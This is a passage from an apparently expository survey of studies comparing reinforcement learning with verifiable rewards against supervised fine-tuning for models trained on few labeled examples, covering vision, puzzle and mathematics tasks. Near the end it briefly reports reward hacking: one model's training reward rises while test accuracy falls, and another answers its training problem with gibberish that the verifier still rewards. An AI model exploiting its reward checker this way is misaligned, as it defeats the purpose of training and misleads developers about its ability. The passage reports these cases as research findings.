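There is a better reason to expect RLVR to outperform SFT in object detection, where the model has to draw a box around each object of a given kind. If the model writes numbers digit by digit, SFT treats each coordinate as a string. When the true edge of a box is at 400, a prediction of 399 shares no digit with the label, while 499 shares the first one. The SFT loss can therefore be lower for the much worse box.

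The reward in *Visual-RFT* measures the geometry instead. It uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. Two identical boxes score 1. If one of them slides sideways by half its width, the shared area is half a box and the covered area is one and a half, so the IoU is 1/3. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{IoU}} + R_{\text{conf}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

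where R_IoU is the average IoU of the boxes that the model drew, and any box below a threshold of 0.5 counts as zero. The model also states a confidence c for each box. It earns c if the box matches an object and 1 − c if it doesn't, and R_conf is the average over the boxes.

If the model draws one box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, and a second box around nothing with a confidence of 0.3, R_IoU is 0.4 and R_conf is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. With one point for format, the total is 2.2. Without the false box it would be 2.7, so the reward discourages false alarms. But the formula, as written, does not reward the model for finding every object. If a photograph shows two dogs and the model boxes only one, with an IoU of 0.8, R_IoU is 0.8. If it boxes both, with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6, R_IoU falls to 0.7.

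The trained models still did well on mean average precision (mAP), a 0-to-100 measure that does count missed objects. Liu and colleagues trained with 200 steps of each method on eight everyday categories from COCO, a large collection of labeled photographs. The untrained 2-billion-parameter model scored 19.6. With one image per category (eight in all), SFT left it at 19.5 and RLVR raised it to 33.6. With sixteen images per category, SFT reached 31.3 and RLVR 46.8. On six rare categories from the LVIS collection, with at most ten training images each, the untrained model scored 4.0, SFT 10.0 and RLVR 19.4.

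The gap was smaller with a stronger starting model. With four images per COCO category, RLVR led SFT by 15.4 points on the 2-billion-parameter model and by 10.2 on a 7-billion-parameter one. The SFT model again trained only on bare labels, in this case coordinates. Zhu and colleagues re-ran only the classification tasks, so better-tuned SFT might narrow this gap too.

*Visual-RFT++* adds evidence that the reward's settings matter less than the choice of method. With eight images per category, Liu and colleagues got a score of 47.4 with the IoU threshold at 0.5, 45.1 at 0.3 and 43.6 at 0.7. Halving the weight of any one of the three rewards lowered the score by 1.7 to 3.4 points. Every variant stayed well above SFT's 30.2. In another new test, they trained models on ten images from each of 48 categories and tested them on finding objects from 17 others. SFT raised the smaller model's score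 from 9.6 to 16.7, and RLVR raised it to 27.9.

### A number puzzle and a logic test

The claim that RLVR suits small text datasets rests partly on an early experiment by Predibase, which sold a platform offering both RLVR and supervised fine-tuning. In *How Reinforcement Learning Beats Supervised Fine-Tuning When Data is Scarce*, Addair and Garg (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of two tasks, using LoRA throughout.

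One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player writes an arithmetic expression that reaches a target such as 26 from numbers such as 3, 5 and 7. The SFT model was trained on solutions that a program had found by brute force, which gave only the finished expression and no reasoning. The RLVR model could reason before answering and was rewarded if its expression worked. RLVR did better at all three training set sizes. SFT did badly at every size, and with 1,000 examples it made the model considerably worse than it had been before training.

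Addair and Garg report that RLVR improved on the prompted model by 18% with 10 examples and by 60% with 100. The prompted model was the untrained model with the same training examples in its prompt, and its score began to fall with 100 examples. Part of the increase from 18% to 60% therefore comes from a weaker baseline.

The other task was LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning. With 10 examples, RLVR did best and SFT fell below the untrained model. With about 100 or more, SFT was ahead, though the differences were small. These results fit the company's rule of thumb to prefer RLVR with fewer than 100 labels, but they come from one model on one test at three dataset sizes.

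The SFT runs may also have been too long. The standard setting was 1,000 steps with eight examples each. If the runs with ten examples used this setting, the model trained on each answer 800 times, and almost any model would have memorized them long before the end. Stopping early is the usual remedy, but it needs validation data.

### How a bare answer can make a model worse

SFT on correct final answers can leave a model worse than no training at all. In the problem of Mira's pencils, where the label is only 69, a model before training would typically write 7 × 12 = 84, then use that line to work out 84 − 15. SFT on the label trains it to write "69" straight after the question, so it has to do both calculations before its first token. It also learns to answer similar questions this way, and stops showing its work on problems where it needs to. The harm is greater in Countdown, because finding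 a solution usually means trying several combinations and rejecting most of them.

With only ten answers, the model can also lower its loss by memorizing which string goes with which question, without learning anything about arithmetic.

RLVR uses the same label, "69", to check the model's answer rather than as a training target. The model writes its own output, and if the answer is right, training makes the whole output more likely, including the lines of working. Demonstrations that include the reasoning also avoid the problem. *Visual-RFT* and Predibase did not test such demonstrations, but in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), SFT on 2,000 examples matched or beat reinforcement learning on 20,000.

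Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, found a hint that SFT can stop a model's answers from depending on its reasoning. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to identify aircraft, with and without a prompt to think first. Thinking first lowered accuracy by 7.9 points before SFT, but after SFT the two scores were almost identical, at 75.85% and 75.84%. The simplest explanation is that the trained model gave the same answers whatever it wrote beforehand.

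Lost reasoning can't explain the original *Visual-RFT* result, because reasoning barely helps a model name a flower. The more likely cause is that training changed all 2 billion weights to fit a few hundred names and damaged the model's other knowledge. The recovery with LoRA fits this explanation, but it would also fit a learning rate that was too high. LoRA doesn't fix lost reasoning, since Predibase used it for the Countdown runs that failed.

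### Whether reasoning has to help first

Addair and Garg attribute their split result to how much step-by-step reasoning helped the model before training. Asking the model to think step by step clearly improved its Countdown score. On LogiQA, it raised the score by about 2% with no examples in the prompt and lowered it by about 2% with ten. They conclude that RLVR will clearly do better where step-by-step reasoning already helps, because RLVR can then refine that reasoning. Checking this condition takes an afternoon of running the untrained model with and without the instruction to think step by step.

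The condition does not hold in general, at least for images. Chen and colleagues trained with SFT and with RLVR for 300 steps each on three tasks: judging whether a banner carries a negative message, identifying aircraft, and answering questions about spatial relations. Only the banner task had a small training set. Each cell gives the score without thinking, then the score with thinking.

| Task | Training images | Untrained | SFT | RLVR |
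|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banners | 331 | 80.7 / 80.1 | 90.7 / 90.2 | 97.2 / 97.8 |
| Aircraft | about 6,000 | 55.5 / 47.6 | 75.9 / 75.8 | 63.6 / 83.3 |
| Spatial questions | about 15,000 | 56.9 / 49.8 | 58.2 / 59.6 | 61.0 / 62.2 |

Reasoning lowered the untrained model's scores on all three tasks, so under Predibase's condition RLVR should have helped little, yet it beat SFT on all three. The re-run by Zhu and colleagues fits the condition even less well. Reasoning raised the untrained model's score by 10 points on pets, where SFT did slightly better than RLVR, and lowered it by 26 points on cars, the only task where RLVR did better than SFT.

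RLVR may not need the reasoning on such tasks. When Zhu and colleagues ran it with a prompt that asked only for the answer, accuracy was 75.8% on aircraft and 95.8% on cars, within 0.2 points of the runs with reasoning. In the runs that asked for reasoning, the model wrote less of it as training went on, and accuracy fell when they added a reward for writing more. Chen and colleagues saw the same drop on aircraft, but found that longer reasoning helped on spatial questions.

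The two studies' results on aircraft seem to conflict because the models were prompted differently. Chen and colleagues trained their RLVR model to think, then switched the thinking off for the test, and the model lost 20 points without it. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested with the same kind of prompt. A model should be used with the same kind of prompt it was trained with.

Other researchers have started to leave the reasoning out. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) uses a default setup in which the model may not reason and is rewarded only for an exact match with the label. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it unclear how much of RLVR's benefit on visual tasks comes from thinking, and points out that the non-thinking version of Qwen3-VL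 locates objects better than the thinking version.

A model may still reason when the prompt asks only for an answer. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied models that can switch between a thinking mode and a direct one, and found that much of the gain from training in the direct mode came from thinking-mode behavior appearing in the direct answers. If outputs get longer during a run that forbids reasoning, this may be happening.

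So a large benefit from step-by-step prompting is a good reason to avoid SFT on bare answers. If the benefit is small or negative, SFT is a serious alternative and takes far less compute to try, though RLVR may still be the better choice.

### Searching, arithmetic and chest images

Outside everyday photographs and puzzles, comparisons with so few labels are rarer, and several of them lack a proper SFT run. In *Visual-RFT++*, Liu and colleagues used 20 hand-written examples to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web. Its token-F1 on 150 test questions rose from 53.5 to 63.8, while prompting the untrained model to use the same search tool gave 55.7. But the examples included the annotators' search queries as well as final answers, and the reward compared the model's queries with theirs. The researchers also didn't train an SFT model on the 20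 examples, so the test can't show which method uses them better.

The same paper shows that rewarding imitation can make a model worse. The model was trained on 1,200 examples to write code that repairs or crops an image. The standard reward raised token-F1 from the untrained model's 32.1 to 50.7, but a reward for resembling a reference program lowered it to 28.4, probably because it penalized programs that worked but looked different.

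RLVR can also make a model worse. In a bachelor's thesis, *No Supervision, No Problem*, Steringa ran GRPO on 240 school mathematics problems, five times for each of four small models. The three models with 1.5 billion parameters improved, the best from 72% to 79%. The model with 0.5 billion parameters fell from 45% to 12%. It learned to produce the required tags but cut its answers to about 30 tokens, too few to work through the problems. This evidence is weak because the test had only 60 problems and the untrained models got a different prompt and more lenient scoring, but a drop that large is hard to explain by scoring alone.

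*Supplementary Material for Visual-RFT* (2025) describes an instructive failure on a medical test, in which the 2-billion-parameter model classified chest images as normal, COVID-19 or pneumonia. The untrained model labeled nearly all of them normal.

| Images per class | Method | Overall | Normal | COVID-19 | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 32.3 | 98.0 | 0.3 | 12.4 |
| 1 | SFT | 29.3 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
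| 1 | RLVR | 33.2 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| 4 | SFT | 29.0 | 41.8 | 35.9 | 6.3 |
| 4 | RLVR | 42.3 | 90.3 | 8.0 | 43.4 |
| 8 | SFT | 36.8 | 44.5 | 28.8 | 40.5 |
| 8 | RLVR | 53.9 | 95.8 | 42.3 | 28.5 |

With one image per class, neither method helped. RLVR reached 33.2%, about the same as random guessing among three classes (33.3%). The formula for mixed groups may explain why. If a model's chance of success on one training image is roughly its accuracy on that class, a group of eight rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers only about 2% of the time for the COVID-19 image, compared with about 65% for the pneumonia image. Pneumonia is also the only class on which RLVR improved.

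With eight images per class, or 24 in all, RLVR scored nearly 54%, 17 points ahead of SFT. That score is still too low to be useful in a clinic, and the model missed more than half of the COVID-19 cases. With four images per class, though, SFT recognized 35.9% of those cases and RLVR only 8.0%. SFT also raised many false alarms on healthy patients, but it had at least taught the model to answer COVID-19, which it almost never did on its own.

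## When the few examples are full worked solutions

SFT does much better when the training examples include the reasoning, because the model no longer learns to jump straight to the answer. In several experiments of this kind SFT beats RLVR, once by 50 points. But this approach requires full solutions, and in most of these experiments a stronger language model wrote them. Some of the RLVR runs were also very short.

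### Two thousand solutions against twenty thousand answers

The most direct comparison is *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which trained four Qwen vision-language models on problems about geometry, charts, tables and school science. The problems for SFT and RLVR came from the same source. For SFT, each problem came with a solution written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B or the 32-billion-parameter version. For RLVR, the reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four visual mathematics benchmarks after training on the full datasets (about 50,000 solutions for SFT and 30,000 answers for RLVR).

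| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 |

SFT beat GRPO by about 2 points on the three weaker models and trailed it by 0.6 points on the strongest. The researchers attribute this to weak models failing so often that few groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. The DAPO results partly support this explanation. DAPO discards groups that lack this mix, and it improved on GRPO by 1 to 2 points on every model except the weakest, which may have had too few mixed groups. DAPO also matched SFT on the 3-billion-parameter model, so where RLVR overtakes SFT depends on the algorithm as well as the model.

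These datasets are large, so the researchers also trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 20,000 problems. SFT beat GRPO at every size up to 5,000, and SFT on 2,000 solutions did about as well as GRPO on 20,000 answers. With 10,000 problems or more, GRPO kept improving while SFT leveled off or got slightly worse.

GRPO trained for 200 steps at every subset size, according to the settings in the appendix, so it had substantial training even on the small subsets. If it had instead made two passes through the problems in batches of 512, as in the full-data runs, 1,000 problems would have given it only about four batches. The numbers of passes and updates below are calculated from the appendix settings.

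| Problems | SFT passes | SFT updates | GRPO passes in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 78 | 102 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 156 | 51 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 391 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 469 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 3 | 469 | 5 |

GRPO generated about a million rollouts over 200 steps, at 10 per problem, so it used far more computation than SFT even on the smallest subset. The table also suggests why SFT stopped improving. Between 10,000 and 20,000 problems, the number of updates stayed the same and the number of passes halved. Later work on long solutions, described below, found that making fewer passes over more problems usually lowers accuracy when the number of updates is fixed. SFT might have kept improving if the researchers had kept the ten passes.

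### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

Training for a hundred passes over the same problems can reduce test accuracy. When the researchers ran GRPO on the strongest model with 5,000 and 10,000 problems, the training reward rose throughout, but accuracy on the test benchmarks rose at first, leveled off and then fell. Someone tracking only the reward would have missed the decline.

The paper calls this reward hacking, meaning the model exploits a weakness in the scorer, but memorization would produce the same curves. In 200 steps, the model attempts each of 5,000 problems about 200 times. Every time it reaches the right answer, training makes that answer more likely for that problem, even if the reasoning was wrong or the model guessed. Training scores may therefore not show how well the model solves new problems, even if the verifier makes no mistakes on the training problems.

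This weakens the small-data comparison somewhat. If the GRPO scores come from the end of the 200 steps, some may be past the peak, and stopping earlier might have brought them closer to SFT's. With 1,000 problems, it is worth setting aside about 100, testing saved versions of the model on them during training, and keeping the best version. This leaves a tenth less data for training, but the reward can't show which version is best.

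### What the teacher model contributes

The researchers sampled the 2,000 solutions from the two larger Qwen models and used rejection sampling, which normally means keeping only the solutions that reach the known answer. SFT therefore used the same kind of answer label as RLVR, but it also drew on the problem-solving ability of a 32-billion-parameter model. The GRPO models were trained only on their own attempts.

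This gives a second explanation for the pattern across models. The weakest student scored 30.3% before training and even the smaller of its two teachers scores 48.9%, so it had much to learn from them. The strongest student was one of its own two teachers. SFT's lead may have disappeared there because that student had less to learn from its teachers, not only because GRPO had more mixed groups. The researchers didn't run SFT on each model's own correct solutions, which would separate the two explanations.

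The result is also useful to someone who has answers but no worked solutions, because a stronger model can generate the solutions in an afternoon. Sampling that model four times on each of 2,000 problems takes 8,000 outputs, compared with a million rollouts for GRPO. However, filtering out wrong answers removes every problem the stronger model can't solve, and those may be the ones that matter. If no available model can do the task, an expert has to write the solutions, which makes SFT the expensive option again.

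### Diagnosing broken training runs

SFT has its widest margin on a dataset that needed no teacher model. For *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) wrote a program that generates descriptions of faulty model-training jobs, with settings, log excerpts and performance summaries. The model has to return a JSON record (structured text that software can read) that names the fault, gives quantities such as the true batch size, and corrects the settings. A checker compares each part with the correct values and gives partial credit, for a total score between 0 and 1.

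They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 tasks, with two passes of SFT on the correct records, with GRPO, and with SFT followed by GRPO.

| Test set | Untrained | GRPO | SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (200 tasks) | 0.309 | 0.325 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| Out-of-distribution (241 tasks) | 0.340 | 0.370 | 0.855 | 0.858 |

SFT gained about 52 points out of 100 on both test sets, while GRPO alone gained 1.6 and 3.0. The researchers had decided in advance to judge GRPO after SFT on tasks with calculations or interacting faults. On these tasks, it added 0.22 points on the hard set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to +0.51) and 0.33 points on the out-of-distribution set (+0.02 to +0.68). The second gain is detectable but too small to justify the extra training. The out-of-distribution tasks had new wordings and new variants of familiar faults, so they don't test transfer to another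 subject. The intervals also don't include variation between training runs, because there was only one run of each kind.

The GRPO runs were very small. They took 60 steps of 16 prompts each, or 960 tasks, which is less than one pass through the 1,200. With 8 rollouts per prompt, that makes 7,680 rollouts, and the GRPO runs in the vision study had more than 130 times as many. Sagtani and Garg rightly limit their claim to this scale. The experiment is good evidence that 1,200 correct records can teach this task, but we can't infer much from it about what a full RLVR run would do.

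They suggest another reason why GRPO added so little after SFT. They scored three sampled answers for each task that the SFT model didn't solve perfectly, and all three got exactly the same score on 95 of 160 hard tasks and 89 of 163 out-of-distribution tasks. The model seemed to make the same mistake every time, which would leave GRPO with few groups of answers whose scores differed.

Three matching scores are only weak evidence that a group of eight would match, though. Suppose a model gets its usual score 84% of the time and one other score 16% of the time. Three samples would then match about 60% of the time, as they did here, but a group of eight would still contain both scores 75% of the time. Repeated errors probably reduced what GRPO could learn, but the short run is at least as likely a cause. Scoring eight or sixteen answers per task after SFT would take little compute and would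 show how often groups have mixed scores before running a second stage.

### Whether a JSON record is a worked solution

SFT beat RLVR by 50 points on Sagtani and Garg's records, which contain no explanation and so are answer-only labels by the usual definition. On the Countdown number puzzle, SFT on such labels did badly. Using RLVR for bare answers and SFT for worked solutions is therefore too simple a rule, since these records don't fit neatly into either category.

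Part of the difference is that the records include intermediate results. A record for the pencil problem might read "bought: 84, left: 69". A model that learns to produce this record writes 84 first and can use it to calculate 69. The record therefore provides some of the benefit of a worked solution without any prose. The order of the fields matters, because if "left" came first, the model would have to do the whole calculation before writing any number, as it does with a bare "69".

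Other parts of the task need recognition more than calculation. The untrained model scored 0.100 on eight of the out-of-distribution tasks, which covered four kinds of problem. GRPO left the average for each kind at 0.100, and SFT raised each to 1.000. The untrained model almost never named the right fault, so GRPO probably had no correct answers to reward, while SFT trained the model on a record that showed what to write. The COVID-19 images in the last section were a similar case, since the untrained model almost never labeled them correctly.

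The training and test tasks were also very similar. One program generated them all from 30 templates, with an average of 40 training tasks per template, and every training record was correct. A company with 1,200 real incident reports would have messier problems, some wrong labels, and many faults that occur only once. SFT would probably gain less from that data, but RLVR might too, because it would reward answers that match the same wrong labels.

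Two things matter more than the presence of prose, which is a poor guide: whether the target contains something the model wouldn't have produced by itself, and whether the model can write down the steps it needs before it answers. A dataset designer can often add those steps with little effort, for example by putting subtotals before the total in an invoice record.

### Six hundred critiques of one problem

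A teacher model can also produce far more text from each problem. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) introduced a method in which the model reads a problem together with an attempted solution and learns to write a critique of the attempt. For the pencil problem, the attempt might stop at 84, and the target critique would be that the multiplication is right but the solution leaves out the 15 pencils given away, so the answer should be 69. The training is ordinary SFT with a different target.

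In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on 50,000 critiques from OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.4% after SFT on GPT-4o's own solutions to the same questions. Training on critiques from the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, so about 5 points depended on the quality of the model that wrote the critiques.

In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) then cut the number of problems to one. Ten models each wrote 10 solutions to it, and seven stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic each critiqued all 100, producing 700 critiques. The researchers removed faulty critiques and the longest and shortest ones, leaving 600. For the problem they used most, those 600 came to roughly 370,000 tokens of training text. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks,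 in percent.

| Model | Untrained | SFT, one problem | RLVR, one problem | Critiques, one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | not reported | 36.0 |

The models in the SFT column are a good control because they trained on 600 correct solutions to the same problem, from the same seven teachers. All four got worse, so text from a strong teacher is not enough. The solutions go through much the same steps, while critiques deal with many different attempts and mistakes. Variety among the attempts mattered. When all 100 came from a single model, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged only 37.6% or 38.7%, depending on which model wrote them.

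The comparison with RLVR is less reliable. Wang, Nie and colleagues took the RLVR scores from the earlier one-problem study instead of running RLVR themselves. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the 2-point lead comes entirely from Minerva, where critiques scored 40.4% and RLVR 27.9%. The averages on the other five benchmarks are nearly equal, at 42.5% and 42.6%. The gain over the untrained model also depends on how that model is tested. A more careful outside evaluation scored it at 32.2%, which reduces the gain from 15 points to 10.

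Training on critiques took about 5 GPU-hours, while RLVR needed more than 120 to reach a similar score on MATH500. The 5 hours don't include the compute used by the ten models that wrote solutions or the seven that critiqued them. Buying 700 critiques is cheap, so the method is probably still less expensive than RLVR for anyone who can use such models. The method used one training problem, but the researchers also used 500 separate labeled mathematics problems for validation, to choose the best version of each model. They report mixed results on models that were already strong at reasoning.

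Some of the critiques were also wrong. In the sample that the paper prints, the teacher approves an answer of 12 miles per hour to a problem about wind on a sail, where the correct answer is about 12.7. To confirm the 12, the teacher multiplies 1,728 by 4, divides by 256 and gets 32 instead of 27. A model that improves by imitating this kind of text is probably learning the habit of checking more than it is learning arithmetic.

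### A thousand long solutions

Two papers from early 2025 made a similar case for ordinary SFT. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions from a pool of 59,000 and collected long solutions from Google's Gemini. SFT on these solutions took 7 GPU-hours and raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%, or one more problem out of 30.

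Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same model on solutions to 817 problems and reached 57.1%. (They measured its score before fine-tuning as 16.5%, not 26.7%, which shows how much AIME scores depend on the test procedure.) When they trained the older Qwen1.5-32B on the same solutions, it scored only 10.0%. The two models have the same number of parameters, but the newer one had been trained on much better mathematical text before fine-tuning. Both papers conclude that the solutions bring out abilities the model already has. The small training sets were also heavily selected. In *LIMO*, several strong models filtered tens of millions of problems down to the final 817.

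Later work supports using few solutions but casts doubt on the need to select them carefully. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted the AIME 2024 problems by difficulty and trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on randomly chosen solutions from DeepSeek-R1. On the medium problems, accuracy rose from about 10% to about 90% with 500 to 1,000 solutions, whatever branch of mathematics they came from. Careful selection changed the results by only about one point. On the hard problems, models trained on about 1,000 solutions got roughly 25%, and accuracy levelled off at about 65% with much larger datasets. A thousand solutions can teach a capable model to work at length and check its work, but they don't make it reliable over many difficult steps.

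The choice of teacher model mattered more than the choice of problems. Sun and colleagues got better results from DeepSeek-R1's solutions than from Gemini's on the same 1,000 questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that Muennighoff and colleagues switched from Gemini's solutions to DeepSeek-R1's for their follow-up model, s1.1, which they call better than the original.

Correct final answers mattered surprisingly little. Only 53.6% of the solutions in *s1* were correct, by the researchers' own grading. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained only on solutions with correct answers with one trained only on solutions with wrong answers. After 16 passes over 400 solutions, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, and the other scored 37.3%. The researchers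 suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and so contained more useful attempts. Correctness still matters for short targets, because a wrong answer is only a few tokens among thousands in a long solution but is the whole target when the example is a bare label.

Their main finding is that training many times on a few solutions can work better than training once on many. They kept the number of updates at 51,200 and trained Olmo3-7B either once on 51,200 solutions or 128 times on 400. Average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions was 17.2% after the single pass and 38.4% after the 128 passes. Much of the difference arose because models trained for one pass often didn't finish their answers. They reached the end only 24% of the time, compared with 89% after 32 passes.

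A person with 400 long solutions should train on them many times before looking for more. How many passes help depends on the model. Olmo3-7B's score stayed level from about 16 passes onward, but Qwen3-4B's peaked at 29.1% after 8 passes and fell to 12.4% after 128. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend stopping when the model predicts nearly every token of its training solutions correctly. For Qwen3-4B that would have been a little late, so performance on held-out problems is a safer guide to when to stop.

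The teacher's ability still limits how well the student does. The same student's best average was 35.5% when it learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 21.6% when it learned from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Giving it more of the weaker teacher's solutions didn't help.

### Small models and long solutions

With the full datasets in the vision study, SFT beat GRPO on all but the strongest model. However, training on long solutions from a very strong teacher can make a small model worse. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. With 8,000 solutions, Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy on mathematics, and even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%. The larger models recovered and then improved with more solutions, but Qwen2.5-0.5B stayed below its starting score even with 220,000.

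Their explanation is that small models learn the style before the skill. After training on 8,000 solutions, the share of answers in which Qwen models stopped to reconsider rose from under 5% to about 75%. The answers became much longer, and every extra step was another chance to make a mistake. On simple chains of arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and the model lost 30% of its accuracy.

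The number of updates may partly explain these results too. Luo and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset size, so the larger datasets probably brought more updates as well as more solutions. Some models that seemed to need 32,000 solutions might have recovered by training longer on 8,000. Longer training wouldn't have been enough for the smallest models, which had plenty of updates and still fell short.

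For small models, RLVR on about a thousand problems can work better than SFT, even when full worked solutions are available. In *LIMR*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 40.5% on three mathematics tests. SFT on the *s1* solutions lowered the average to 38.0%, while SFT on the *LIMO* solutions raised it to 45.7%. Reinforcement learning on 1,389 selected problems, using only their answers, raised it to 58.1%.

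That last figure overstates what RLVR can do with few examples, because Li and colleagues chose the 1,389 problems by first training on all 8,523 and recording how the reward on each one developed. Someone who has only 1,389 problems can't do that. With a random selection, RLVR scored 49.4%, less than 4 points above SFT on the *LIMO* solutions. The two methods also trained on different problems. The *LIMO* set consists of problems that much stronger models often get wrong, which one would be unlikely to choose for a 7-billion-parameter student.

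A better-matched teacher might close the remaining gap. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students tended to learn more from short solutions than from long ones, and that some did worse with a large teacher than with a small one. Large students showed the reverse. This may be why SFT worked so well in the vision study, where the solutions came from ordinary Qwen models of the same family instead of a specialized reasoning model. For a student of 3 billion parameters or fewer, it makes sense to try a few hundred short solutions from a moderately larger model in the same family before generating long ones with the strongest model available.

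## How many problems are needed, and which ones

Even *LIMR*'s 1,389 problems are far more than the minimum. When Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model on one problem, it did about as well as the same model trained on 1,209. Other models gained less from a single problem, and nothing on some subjects, so the practical question is how many more problems a dataset needs.

### One problem about the wind

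The pressure P of the wind on a sail varies with the area A of the sail and the cube of the wind's speed V. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. How fast is the wind when the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds?

The first set of numbers gives k = 1/256 in the formula P = kAV³. The second then gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.7. The dataset's label, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

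The untrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, usually solves the problem correctly up to the cube root. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% were 12.7 and 6.3% were 12.8. If the verifier accepts only 12.8, a group of eight rollouts has a 41% chance of containing both accepted and rejected answers. Each batch has 128 copies of the problem, so about 52 groups in the first step would have contained both.

Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 72.8% with the sail problem, and to 73.6% with another problem about a circle. Training on 1,209 problems, including both of these, also gave 73.6%. (Part of the rise comes from better answer format, as a control run confirmed.)

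To find the two problems, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps. They recorded its accuracy on each problem during each pass through the data, then ranked the problems by the variance of those accuracies. A problem whose accuracy goes from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has a variance of about 0.09, while one that stays at 0.9 has a variance of zero. The sail problem ranked first and the circle problem thirteenth. Finding one good example this way takes 1,209 labeled examples and an extra training run.

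The search may have been unnecessary. The researchers trained the model on each of 14 problems separately, and the problem ranked last of all 1,209 still raised the MATH500 score to 72.2%, more than several near the top did. Twelve of the 14 gave scores between 64.0% and 74.4%, and the other two gave 54.0% and 45.0%. One of these two had a wrong label and the other was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either.

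For a training problem, having several steps seems to matter more than being hard. When the researchers reduced the sail problem to the step the model most often gets wrong, "calculate the cube root of 2,048", the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 35.0% to 30.0%. They suggest that the full problem leaves more room for different solutions.

With only one problem, a wrong label can do a lot of harm. Changing the label to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, reduced the best MATH500 score from 74.8% to 57.0%. Changing it to an implausibly large number reduced the score less, to 64.4%, because the model never produced that answer and so never learned it. Wrong labels do less harm in larger datasets. With random wrong labels on 60% of the 1,209 problems, the six-benchmark average fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%.

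### Why test scores keep rising

Before step 100, the model was already solving its one training problem nearly every time, but its test scores kept rising. They rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when it trained on the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when it trained on the circle problem. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct, so the model must still have been getting some wrong.

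Wang and colleagues attribute them to an entropy bonus in the training objective, which favors spreading probability over more tokens. The added variety causes an occasional mistake. At 99.5% accuracy, about 4% of groups of eight answers contain a mistake, or about five of the 128 groups in each step. In a group with a single mistake, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each right answer has an advantage of +0.38. They hypothesize that the bonus makes the model try new ways of writing solutions, while the reward discourages those that lead to wrong answers.

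This is unproven, but the experiments are consistent with it. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, added another 0.8. Too much variety is harmful, though. When the researchers trained with the bonus alone, scores rose for a few steps and then fell to zero as the outputs became random.

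Overfitting appeared after about 1,400 steps with the sail problem and 1,800 with the circle problem. The model began to answer the training problem with gibberish in several languages, mixed with the correct solution. The verifier still gave the full reward because it checks only the final answer. On test problems the same model wrote normal solutions, and it scored 74% on MATH500 at step 1,860. With all 1,209 problems, by contrast, test scores stopped improving at about step 1,000, although training accuracy was still below its ceiling after 2,000 steps. Neither the training reward nor the appearance of the training outputs reliably indicates when to stop training.

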